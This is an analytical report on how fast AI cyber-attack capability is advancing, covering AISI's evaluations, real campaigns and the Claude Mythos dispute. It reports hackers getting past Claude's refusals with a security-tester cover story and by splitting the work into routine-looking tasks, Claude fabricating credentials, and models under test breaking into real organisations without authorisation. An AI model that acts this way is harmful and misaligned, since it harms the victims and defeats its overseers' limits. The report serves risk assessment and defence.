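The model does worse as the tasks get longer, so the evaluator fits a falling curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve:

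$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model solves a task that takes an expert time *t*, *h* is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. In the example, *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1 fit well. At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so 1 + *t*/2 = 1.25 and *t* is half an hour.

The same model can have a time horizon of two hours at 50% reliability and thirty minutes at 80%, so a headline figure means little without the success rate. AISI mostly uses 80%. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

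An 80% success rate is a sensible standard for an employee, but an attacker can accept a lower one. The model in the example solves only a fifth of the eight-hour tasks. If it could try one of them ten times without being noticed, and the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 80% horizon therefore underestimates the length of the tasks the model could complete for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

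### How fast the time horizon has grown

AISI tracks how many months the horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is *D* months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/D}$$

In November 2025 AISI put *D* at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Narayan's "five months", in the statement to Parliament, is close to this. The revision raises growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9. Over two years, a thirty-minute horizon would grow to four hours at the slower rate and to about seventeen hours at the faster one.

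AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then beat both trends. Together, the two models prompted warnings from several governments in spring 2026. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process.

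The formula for the horizon, *h*, needs a success rate that falls as tasks get longer. When the rate stays near 100%, as it did here, *h* could be fifteen hours or fifteen hundred. AISI could therefore say that both models were well above the trend, but not by how much, or whether they marked a single jump or the start of faster growth.

AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is based on few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering. That makes it less likely that the speed-up is a quirk of AISI's puzzles.

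The horizons are less certain, because there are only six long tasks and AISI has timed only a handful of experts on them. The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on how hard those particular tasks are for the models and how fast those particular experts are.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that they read and write) per task, which lowers the estimated horizon. It also uses a simple scaffold, the software through which a model operates its tools. Both choices keep results comparable from year to year, but they mean the results underestimate what a well-funded user could achieve. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

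### The Last Ones

An intruder in a real network has to combine many such tasks, remember what earlier steps revealed and try another approach when one fails. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether models can do this. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network of about twenty machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI planted the weaknesses that the attack relies on.

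Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed the cyber range The Last Ones. That month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 soon followed with two of ten. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts per test, the difference between GPT-5.5's two scores could easily be due to chance.

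Going from three successes to six looks like a big improvement, but a long attack magnifies small ones. Suppose that every step must succeed and that each has the same independent chance *q*. The chance of completing all 32 is

$$q^{32}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish only 3% of its attacks. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30%, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. So the newer version of Mythos Preview might have been only two percentage points better at each step. This arithmetic is crude, because an agent can often retry a failed step, but it helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could do well on puzzles and still fail at a complete attack. It is also a reason to be careful with phrases like "the first model to complete". AISI also records the average number of steps each model finishes, which changes more smoothly.

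### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, and published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that security experts recommend and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route.

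Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of a fault in the testing equipment. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's true success rate is very probably high, but twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that it never fails. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. Because both newer models solved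 the test in every completed run, their results now differ only in time and cost. By those measures, GPT-6.2 Astra was well over twice as efficient as its predecessor.

AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer." *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) calls the results evidence of a rapid advance since April.

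AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. But Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Both findings can be true because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a network that follows many good practices is still easier to enter than one that follows all of them.

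### What the tests leave out

Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI devoted much of its technical report to caveats. Most mean that a real attack would be harder than the test, but a few mean it would be easier.

The most important limitation is that no person or AI system was watching the network for intruders or responding to them, although individual machines had automated protection. This makes the models look more dangerous than they would be against a company with an alert security team. Irregular's figures suggest that the difference could be large. GPT-6 Astra was far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at getting into networks, but on tasks that test whether a model can avoid detection, it scored 52% and Sol scored 51%.

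An alarm still helps only if a defender is at work to respond to it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack time was 15.4 hours, so an attack of that length starting at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end before 9:30 on Saturday morning. An undefended test network is therefore a fair simulation of a small firm with no security staff at weekends.

AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. They are a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its safeguards, but AISI did not test how hard either would be.

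The set-up error also helped the models. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but a mistake in the network's configuration let them skip that stage and reach internal systems from the start. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about whether models can get into a company from outside. It is better evidence about what they can do once inside, which is where many real attackers begin after tricking an employee into giving up a password.

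Two smaller choices made the network easier to attack. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A well-run company would have both the protection and the updates. Many companies are months behind on updates, though, so the missing updates make less difference when the test network is compared with theirs.

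It is less clear which way the network's design biases the result. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, so an attacker has less to explore. But it has no real employees or forgotten old systems, both of which give real attackers openings. It also has no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, so the test shows little about how the models would handle them.

The goal was also narrow. A model passed when it gained administrative control, and AISI did not test whether it could then stay hidden, keep its access or do any damage. Solving the range therefore does not show that a model could have shut the company down.

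Other limits make the models look weaker than they are. AISI said that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would deal with the largest of these gaps. But making tests more realistic also carries risks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge in 2026 took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

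### What the NCSC made of Zero Energy

The NCSC responded the same day. KBY Technologies reported that it called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. The networks most at risk were those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed standard, or of the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also expected such attacks to be detectable.

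This is a reasonable reading of a test with no defenders, but it is vague about what a company would most want to know. "Possible" is not a term on the official probability yardstick, and "a proportion" could mean 2% of networks or 60%. AISI's result can't be used to estimate the proportion, because it came from one simulated network that resembles few real ones. An estimate would require testing models on a representative sample of networks, with the owners' permission and their security teams at work.

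The NCSC's advice depends less on that number. The NCSC mostly recommends the same ordinary maintenance that the Five Eyes agencies asked for in June, and it asks companies to update internet-facing systems within hours. This would also help against human attackers, so companies would lose little by doing it if the models turned out to be less capable outside the laboratory.

### When open-weight models might catch up

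Users can remove any safeguards from an open-weight model, so testing these models without safeguards is realistic. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

AISI measured the gap between open and closed models by matching each open model to the closed one that performed most like it. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which is a lag of seven months. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

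If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind the frontier can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as frontier models can. But a single figure for the lag can be misleading. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the puzzles, yet on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models for hacking. AISI puts less weight on the range results because it has so few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI probably underrates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

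The NCSC expects open models to reach a level comparable to the Astra models during 2027. That is consistent with a lag of four to seven months behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026, because open models would then catch up between March and June 2027. But AISI compared open models with closed ones from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and it warned that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. If they can't, they could reach the Astra models' level well after June.

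Price is unlikely to deter attackers. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a criminal could make about seventy attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. However, if the DeepSeek model did no better than in AISI's tests, none of those attempts would finish The Last Ones.

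## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. A few have used a model to carry out most of an attack. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies and security firms, which see only their own customers and choose which cases to publish.

### Help with ordinary tasks

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, collected many everyday examples of attackers using AI in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. In leaked chats, members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. Microsoft's analysts saw North Korean hackers use language models to study publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and to profile targets. Microsoft also found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails than on traditional ones, though this figure measures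 how persuasive the emails were and not how many accounts were stolen.

Criminals have had less success with AI-written malware. The ransomware group FunkSec admitted that AI wrote parts of its code, and a service called Xanthorox AI sells malicious code with instructions for as little as $300. The code often contains serious errors that unskilled buyers can't recognise. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws because their makers relied on templates from the same chatbot, WormGPT. Such flaws can help victims recover their files without paying.

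States have also experimented with AI. The Russian hacking group Fancy Bear built malware called LAMEHUG, which contains ready-made prompts for a language model and uses the answers to gather information. The security company CrowdStrike judged that this did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. LAMEHUG would count as AI-powered malware on almost any definition, so the NCSC's forecast about such malware could come true without much extra harm.

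North Korea has used AI more thoroughly, in a scheme to place its workers in remote jobs at Western technology companies. The workers alter photographs to create false identities, disguise their faces with deepfakes (AI-made video or audio of a person) during interviews, and use coding assistants to hold three or four jobs at once. OpenAI confirmed that they used its models to prepare for interviews and do coding assignments. Tests like AISI's don't measure this kind of threat, because they assess how well a model breaks into systems, and these workers are given access by their employers.

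CrowdStrike thinks that moderately resourced groups gain the most from AI, and CSIS agrees. These groups know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the staff to work quickly. In 2024, however, the NCSC rated the improvement in phishing as largest for the least skilled hackers. The two views are compatible because checking whether an exploit is sound requires a programmer, while almost anyone can tell if an email reads well.

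### From assistance to delegation

The GAO's report describes two cases from 2026 that go further in this direction. In February, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services but relied on passwords stolen in earlier incidents. AI let this person reach more targets, but the attacker got in because the owners had been careless.

In June investigators found that attackers had used AI to build a laboratory for malware. They had several AI agents find new attack techniques in published security research, try them against different security products in test environments, and report the results. This resembles AISI's evaluations, except that the attackers were testing the defences. The GAO's summary mentions no victims, so the case is evidence of intent and growing capability but not yet of harm. A laboratory like this also lets attackers adapt to new defences, which makes it harder to judge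 how easily defenders can adapt.

The clearest case of one person doing far more with AI is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. According to CSIS, a single capable operator used ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. The operator used them to survey hundreds of servers and revise exploits quickly. Claude Code at first refused to help with reconnaissance, but the operator bypassed its safeguards and was carrying out live attacks 40 minutes after the refusal.

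The operator still directed every stage. CSIS concludes that this person achieved much more with AI than they could have without it. That is plausible, but nobody can observe the same person attempting the same break-ins with older tools.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the most famous case of delegation, in which a group used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. It published its account that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

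The hackers built software that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. A single job, such as checking whether a password worked, looked routine on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude was trained to refuse harmful requests, but this story got them past that training for long enough to launch the campaign. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them.

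An attack went roughly like this:

1. A person chose a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness, wrote an exploit and tested whether it would work.
3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords from inside the network and worked out which systems each one opened. A person authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by its value as intelligence.
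6. A person decided what to steal.

Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs that security testers use. The group mainly worked on connecting them to Claude. Evidence suggested that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. At peak times, several requests arrived per second, too fast for a person to have typed them. But Anthropic did not explain what this percentage measures. In one of the two examples it gave with timings, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. By time alone, the human share in these examples was about 3–5%, below the 10–20% that Anthropic gave for the whole campaign. People may have done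 more of other work, such as choosing targets, or Anthropic may have measured the shares by something other than time.

Even if AI did a large share of the labour, by whatever count, people kept much of the control. They made the decisions that turned scanning into a crime against a particular organisation, and they could have stopped each attack at several points.

Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group got into about one target in six. Claude's errors were one obstacle for the hackers, who had to check its results because it reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle has probably shrunk since, because a model can't pass a test like Zero Energy by inventing a password.

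### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained, fairly, that Anthropic had published too little evidence for anyone to check its story. The 13-page report names no victims and does not explain why Anthropic blamed China. It also lacks indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. That may have helped them, but it does not help outside readers check the account.

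Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the report, since it sells AI and the report recommends using AI for defence. It also had reasons to keep quiet, because the report shows that hackers fooled Claude with a simple cover story and that Claude then made things up. Anthropic would probably have left out those details if it had invented the attack to promote its products. The basic event is therefore more credible than the attribution to China or the 80–90% figure, neither of which outsiders can reconstruct from the report.

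The report's broadest conclusion was that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic itself described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. A state could already break into a handful of organisations without Claude, but the campaign does show that using it can save a state a great deal of skilled labour. The Mexican breach is better evidence of what AI can do for an attacker without a state's resources.

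Anthropic has since reported on many more groups. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists 37 of its labels for groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. This doesn't mean there were 37 break-ins, and the number depends on how much misuse there is, how many investigators Anthropic employs and how it separates one group from another. Misuse reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also limited because each company can monitor its own models but not its competitors' or an open-weight model on a criminal's computer.

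### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an intrusion on the night of 26 November 2026. It took a range of online services down as a precaution, but payments continued as normal. Two days later it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026).

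On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of a cyberattack on the British government indicated the use of AI tools. In the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it. His office was more cautious that day, saying only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI. Pat McFadden, now Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that his department believed AI had been used. Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that nobody had explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government had not named a suspect or said which agency had made the judgement about AI.

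Investigators have disclosed little since. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* notes that Canada made a similar statement about its own networks on the same day, and that neither government had shown its evidence. The DWP said it had found no sign that anyone had taken customers' data, although some of the affected systems held personal information. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online on 2 December, but the services for pensions and personal independence payments were still down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. The next day, Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might be intermittent at first.

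Speed is the only specific clue ministers have mentioned, and it is a modest one because attackers have long used ordinary software to automate their work. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes.

How much speed proves depends on how often attacks without AI are also fast. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all attacks on government departments involve AI, and that 80% of those are unusually fast. If 30% of the other attacks are also unusually fast, the chance that a fast attack involved AI is

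$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 73\%$$

If 60% of the other attacks are fast, the chance falls to 57%. Both results count as "likely" on the government's yardstick, and neither would justify "confirming". Investigators may have better evidence that they can't publish.

Even if AI was involved, the attackers may not have needed it. In January the government warned that the public sector faced a "critically high" cyber risk. It also admitted that it could not meet its target of protecting all government organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030 (Martin, 2026, *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'*). Burnham has ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's defences. To estimate the marginal risk from AI in this case, investigators would have to work out whether the same intruders could have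 got in with older tools.

### Break-ins by models under test

In summer 2026, models under test got into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents should be counted separately from attackers' use of AI, because no hostile person chose the victims. The testers were testing whether the models could hack, but had not asked them to attack those organisations. In AISI's own incident, agents overstepped in about 8% of runs, but that figure comes from a single challenge and doesn't show how often models would do the same elsewhere.

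Counting these incidents as attacks by criminals or spies would inflate the record of misuse and lead to the wrong remedies. An AI company can ban a customer who uses its model to rob a bank, but if its own model gets out of a test environment, the company needs to isolate the test network properly, monitor the model and train it to stay within limits.

The incidents are still some evidence of what a hostile user could achieve. Zero Energy was only a simulation, whereas these models got into systems that real organisations were using. They mostly used simple methods, so a low-skilled attacker with similar models might find some real targets easy too. The models also went from looking at a real target to breaking in without anyone's approval, whereas people had approved that step in the 2025 espionage campaign. The division of labour in that campaign may therefore have depended more on what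 the hackers wanted, or what the models of 2025 needed, than on any lasting limit on AI.

The testers ran the models in these cases, so they know AI was responsible. Investigators of ordinary attacks usually have to infer whether it was.

### Why AI use is hard to detect afterwards

A victim sees what reaches its network, but the AI usually runs somewhere else. If a hacker asks a chatbot for a command and then types it, the victim's records contain the same command an expert would have typed from memory. The hacker has the conversation, and so does the company that runs the model if it is a commercial one. If the hacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a record.

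Often there is no malicious code to examine. CSIS cites a finding that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware. Many intruders log in with a stolen password, and investigators can't tell from the password whether a person or a model tricked someone into revealing it.

AI also helps hide who the attacker is. Investigators used to look for a programmer's habits, mistakes in grammar and the hours when a group was active. If a model writes the code and the emails, and AI agents work through the night, those clues weaken. This makes it harder for governments to bring charges or impose sanctions, and it makes wrong guesses about the attacker more likely.

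Investigators therefore tend to learn that an attacker used AI when an AI company finds evidence in its logs, a gang's private chats leak, malware contains prompts, or an attack moves suspiciously fast. None of these reveals a careful attacker who uses an open-weight model for a few slow, well-chosen tasks, so the public record almost certainly undercounts how often attackers use AI.

The public record can miss most AI use and still exaggerate how much difference AI made in the cases it includes. Companies are more likely to publish a dramatic case than a dull one, and officials whose systems have been breached may prefer to blame a powerful new technology rather than an old server. People who expect AI may also see it in attacks that ordinary automation could explain.

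Trends are even harder to interpret. Suppose AI helps with 500 attacks in each of two years, and investigators recognise 20 of them in the first year and 40 in the second because they have become better at looking. The recorded number doubles although the actual number has not changed. Better detection could explain part of the NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but models also improved over that period, so a real increase is quite plausible.

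CrowdStrike's count, which CSIS also cites, shows an 89% increase from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". But this count can rise even if the total number of attacks doesn't. If a gang that already attacks 100 companies a year starts using a chatbot to write its emails, its attacks can be counted in this category.

### Has the total harm risen?

Because AI use is hard to identify, it helps to count all serious attacks, whatever tools the attackers used. If AI had already caused a large increase in harm, the total should have risen, unless better defences or a fall in other attacks offset it. Britain's figures show no such increase up to August 2026.

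| Incidents the NCSC handled | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally significant | 204 | 80 | −61% |
| Less serious | 225 | 257 | +14% |
| Total | 429 | 337 | −21% |

The fall came entirely from nationally significant incidents, while the number of less serious ones rose slightly. The NCSC classed 48% of the incidents it handled as nationally significant in the first year and 24% in the second. Attacks may have become less damaging, perhaps because organisations caught them earlier, or the NCSC may have applied a stricter standard. If that share had stayed at 48%, the second year's count would have been about 160, twice the published figure but still below the first year's 204.

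In 2025 "nationally significant" meant major effects on government services, essential infrastructure, the wider economy or a large share of the population, according to Comms Council UK's *NCSC publish Annual Review 2025* (2025). Two officials could easily disagree about what counts as major. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether the NCSC changed its definition or how it applied it, so the 61% fall is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The 21% fall in the total is less affected by this problem, but it still depends on which victims ask for help and which of them the NCSC decides to support.

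The earlier rise, from 89 to 204 incidents, is no better as evidence about AI, because the number fell back as the models improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* reported that 204 was the highest number the NCSC had recorded. Security On Screen's *NCSC* adds that 18 of the incidents were "highly significant", an increase of almost 50%.

A count of incidents also measures harm poorly. One attack that closes hospitals for a week can do more damage than fifty that officials contain within a day, and these counts don't include money lost or services interrupted. They cover only one country, so they leave out the Mexican agencies, for example.

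The latest year also ended just before the period that worries officials most. The NCSC's reported rise in AI-assisted attacks, the DWP attack and an attack on supermarket software that left British meat suppliers' fridges warming up all belong to the following year's figures. Martin reported that Richard Horne of the NCSC had warned in November that incidents could soon rise to levels Britain had never seen. The highest annual total of nationally significant incidents so far is 204.

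## Was the alarm over Claude Mythos justified?

In April 2026, in the same twelve months that the NCSC's count of serious incidents fell, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic feared how criminals and hostile states would use it. Ministers and bankers took the warning seriously, while several well-known security specialists called it marketing. People on both sides published tests, so outsiders can check much of the argument.

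### Anthropic's claims and the restricted release

On 7 April, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. They said it had found thousands of serious zero-days within weeks. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

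The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

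The largest improvement over earlier models was in building exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. That figure counts successful attempts, not separate flaws, and Firefox's developers had already fixed all the flaws involved. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

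Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join. OpenAI was planning a similar restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

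At launch, outsiders could verify very little of this. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld details of the rest so that attackers could not use them. For some, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the withheld documents that would reveal any later changes. A hash can prove that Anthropic had a particular document when it published the hash, but not that the flaw it describes is serious.

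### The reaction, and Senator Warner's claim

Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) describes bank IT staff working to fix scores of weaknesses. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while other US departments were pressing for access to its model.

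The most alarming claim came from Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 11 June he said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos got into "almost all" of America's classified systems within hours. No government agency has publicly confirmed this, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted. An unnamed US official later reportedly said that Warner had misunderstood. By that account, Rudd spoke of hours instead of weeks, but was describing an exercise in which the government's own testers attacked its networks to find weaknesses. The testers already had access and used Mythos to work faster.

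The two accounts describe very different dangers. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so a test that starts inside one skips what is probably the hardest step for a foreign attacker. If Mythos did cut the testers' work from weeks to hours, it would greatly help skilled people who already had access, such as a spy on the staff. But that would be little evidence of whether an outsider with the model could get in. Nobody has published how many systems the testers tried, what counted as entering one, whether anyone was defending them or how long the same team took without AI. Until someone does, the second-hand claim of "almost all" should be treated as weak evidence either way.

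### Was it a publicity stunt?

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. But his post doesn't support the claim that the danger was invented. He accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help, and wrote that everyone panicking about the consequences "is correct about the problem", even if nobody could say whether the big change had just happened, had come six months earlier or was six months away.

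News coverage made Schneier sound more dismissive than he was. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* reports him as saying that benchmark wins don't equal real-world risk, though this is the reporter's paraphrase. It is still a good point. AISI had just found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert puzzles, but those puzzles had no security team defending them. The point is a weaker objection to Anthropic's main evidence, most of which consisted of unknown flaws in software that people actually use.

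Schneier made a better criticism a few days later, writing with David Lie in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the public had seen a "highlight reel" and did not know how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. Anthropic's closest figure is that human contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Anthropic had sent the contractors its most severe findings after an initial triage, so the sample can't show how many false alarms the unfiltered output contained. It is also weak evidence for Anthropic's extrapolation to thousands of other serious flaws.

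Anthropic could partly answer Schneier and Lie's question. Most of the flaws it described were errors in how a program handles memory, and a standard tool can confirm these automatically by detecting the faulty access when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues had not yet found a false positive of this kind in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The question remains unanswered for flaws that cause no crash, such as a login check that an intruder can skip. The independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures that Schneier and Lie propose would answer it.

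By June, the criticism had hardened. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models did, and complained that Anthropic refuses to release its data. Without that data, he had good reason to doubt the company's claim but not enough evidence to declare it false.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

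Schneier relied on work by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the relevant pieces of code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the first, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could give an attacker full control of a server. One fully worked out the second, the old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a counter that wraps round so that one number can look both too low and too high.

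However, the models did not have to search for the faulty code. Fort's team isolated the function, explained its context and asked the models what was wrong with it. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt even told them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap round. Mythos had started with a whole project and a general request. Fort acknowledged this difference and wrote that the experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit such a flaw by themselves.

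A reader then asked whether the models could tell when someone had fixed the flaw. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time. A repaired function looks a lot like a broken one, so the error rate on ordinary code should be lower. But when flaws are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 functions out of 10,000 are faulty, and a model catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the sound ones. Someone would have to check about 110 alarms, of which about 100 would be false.

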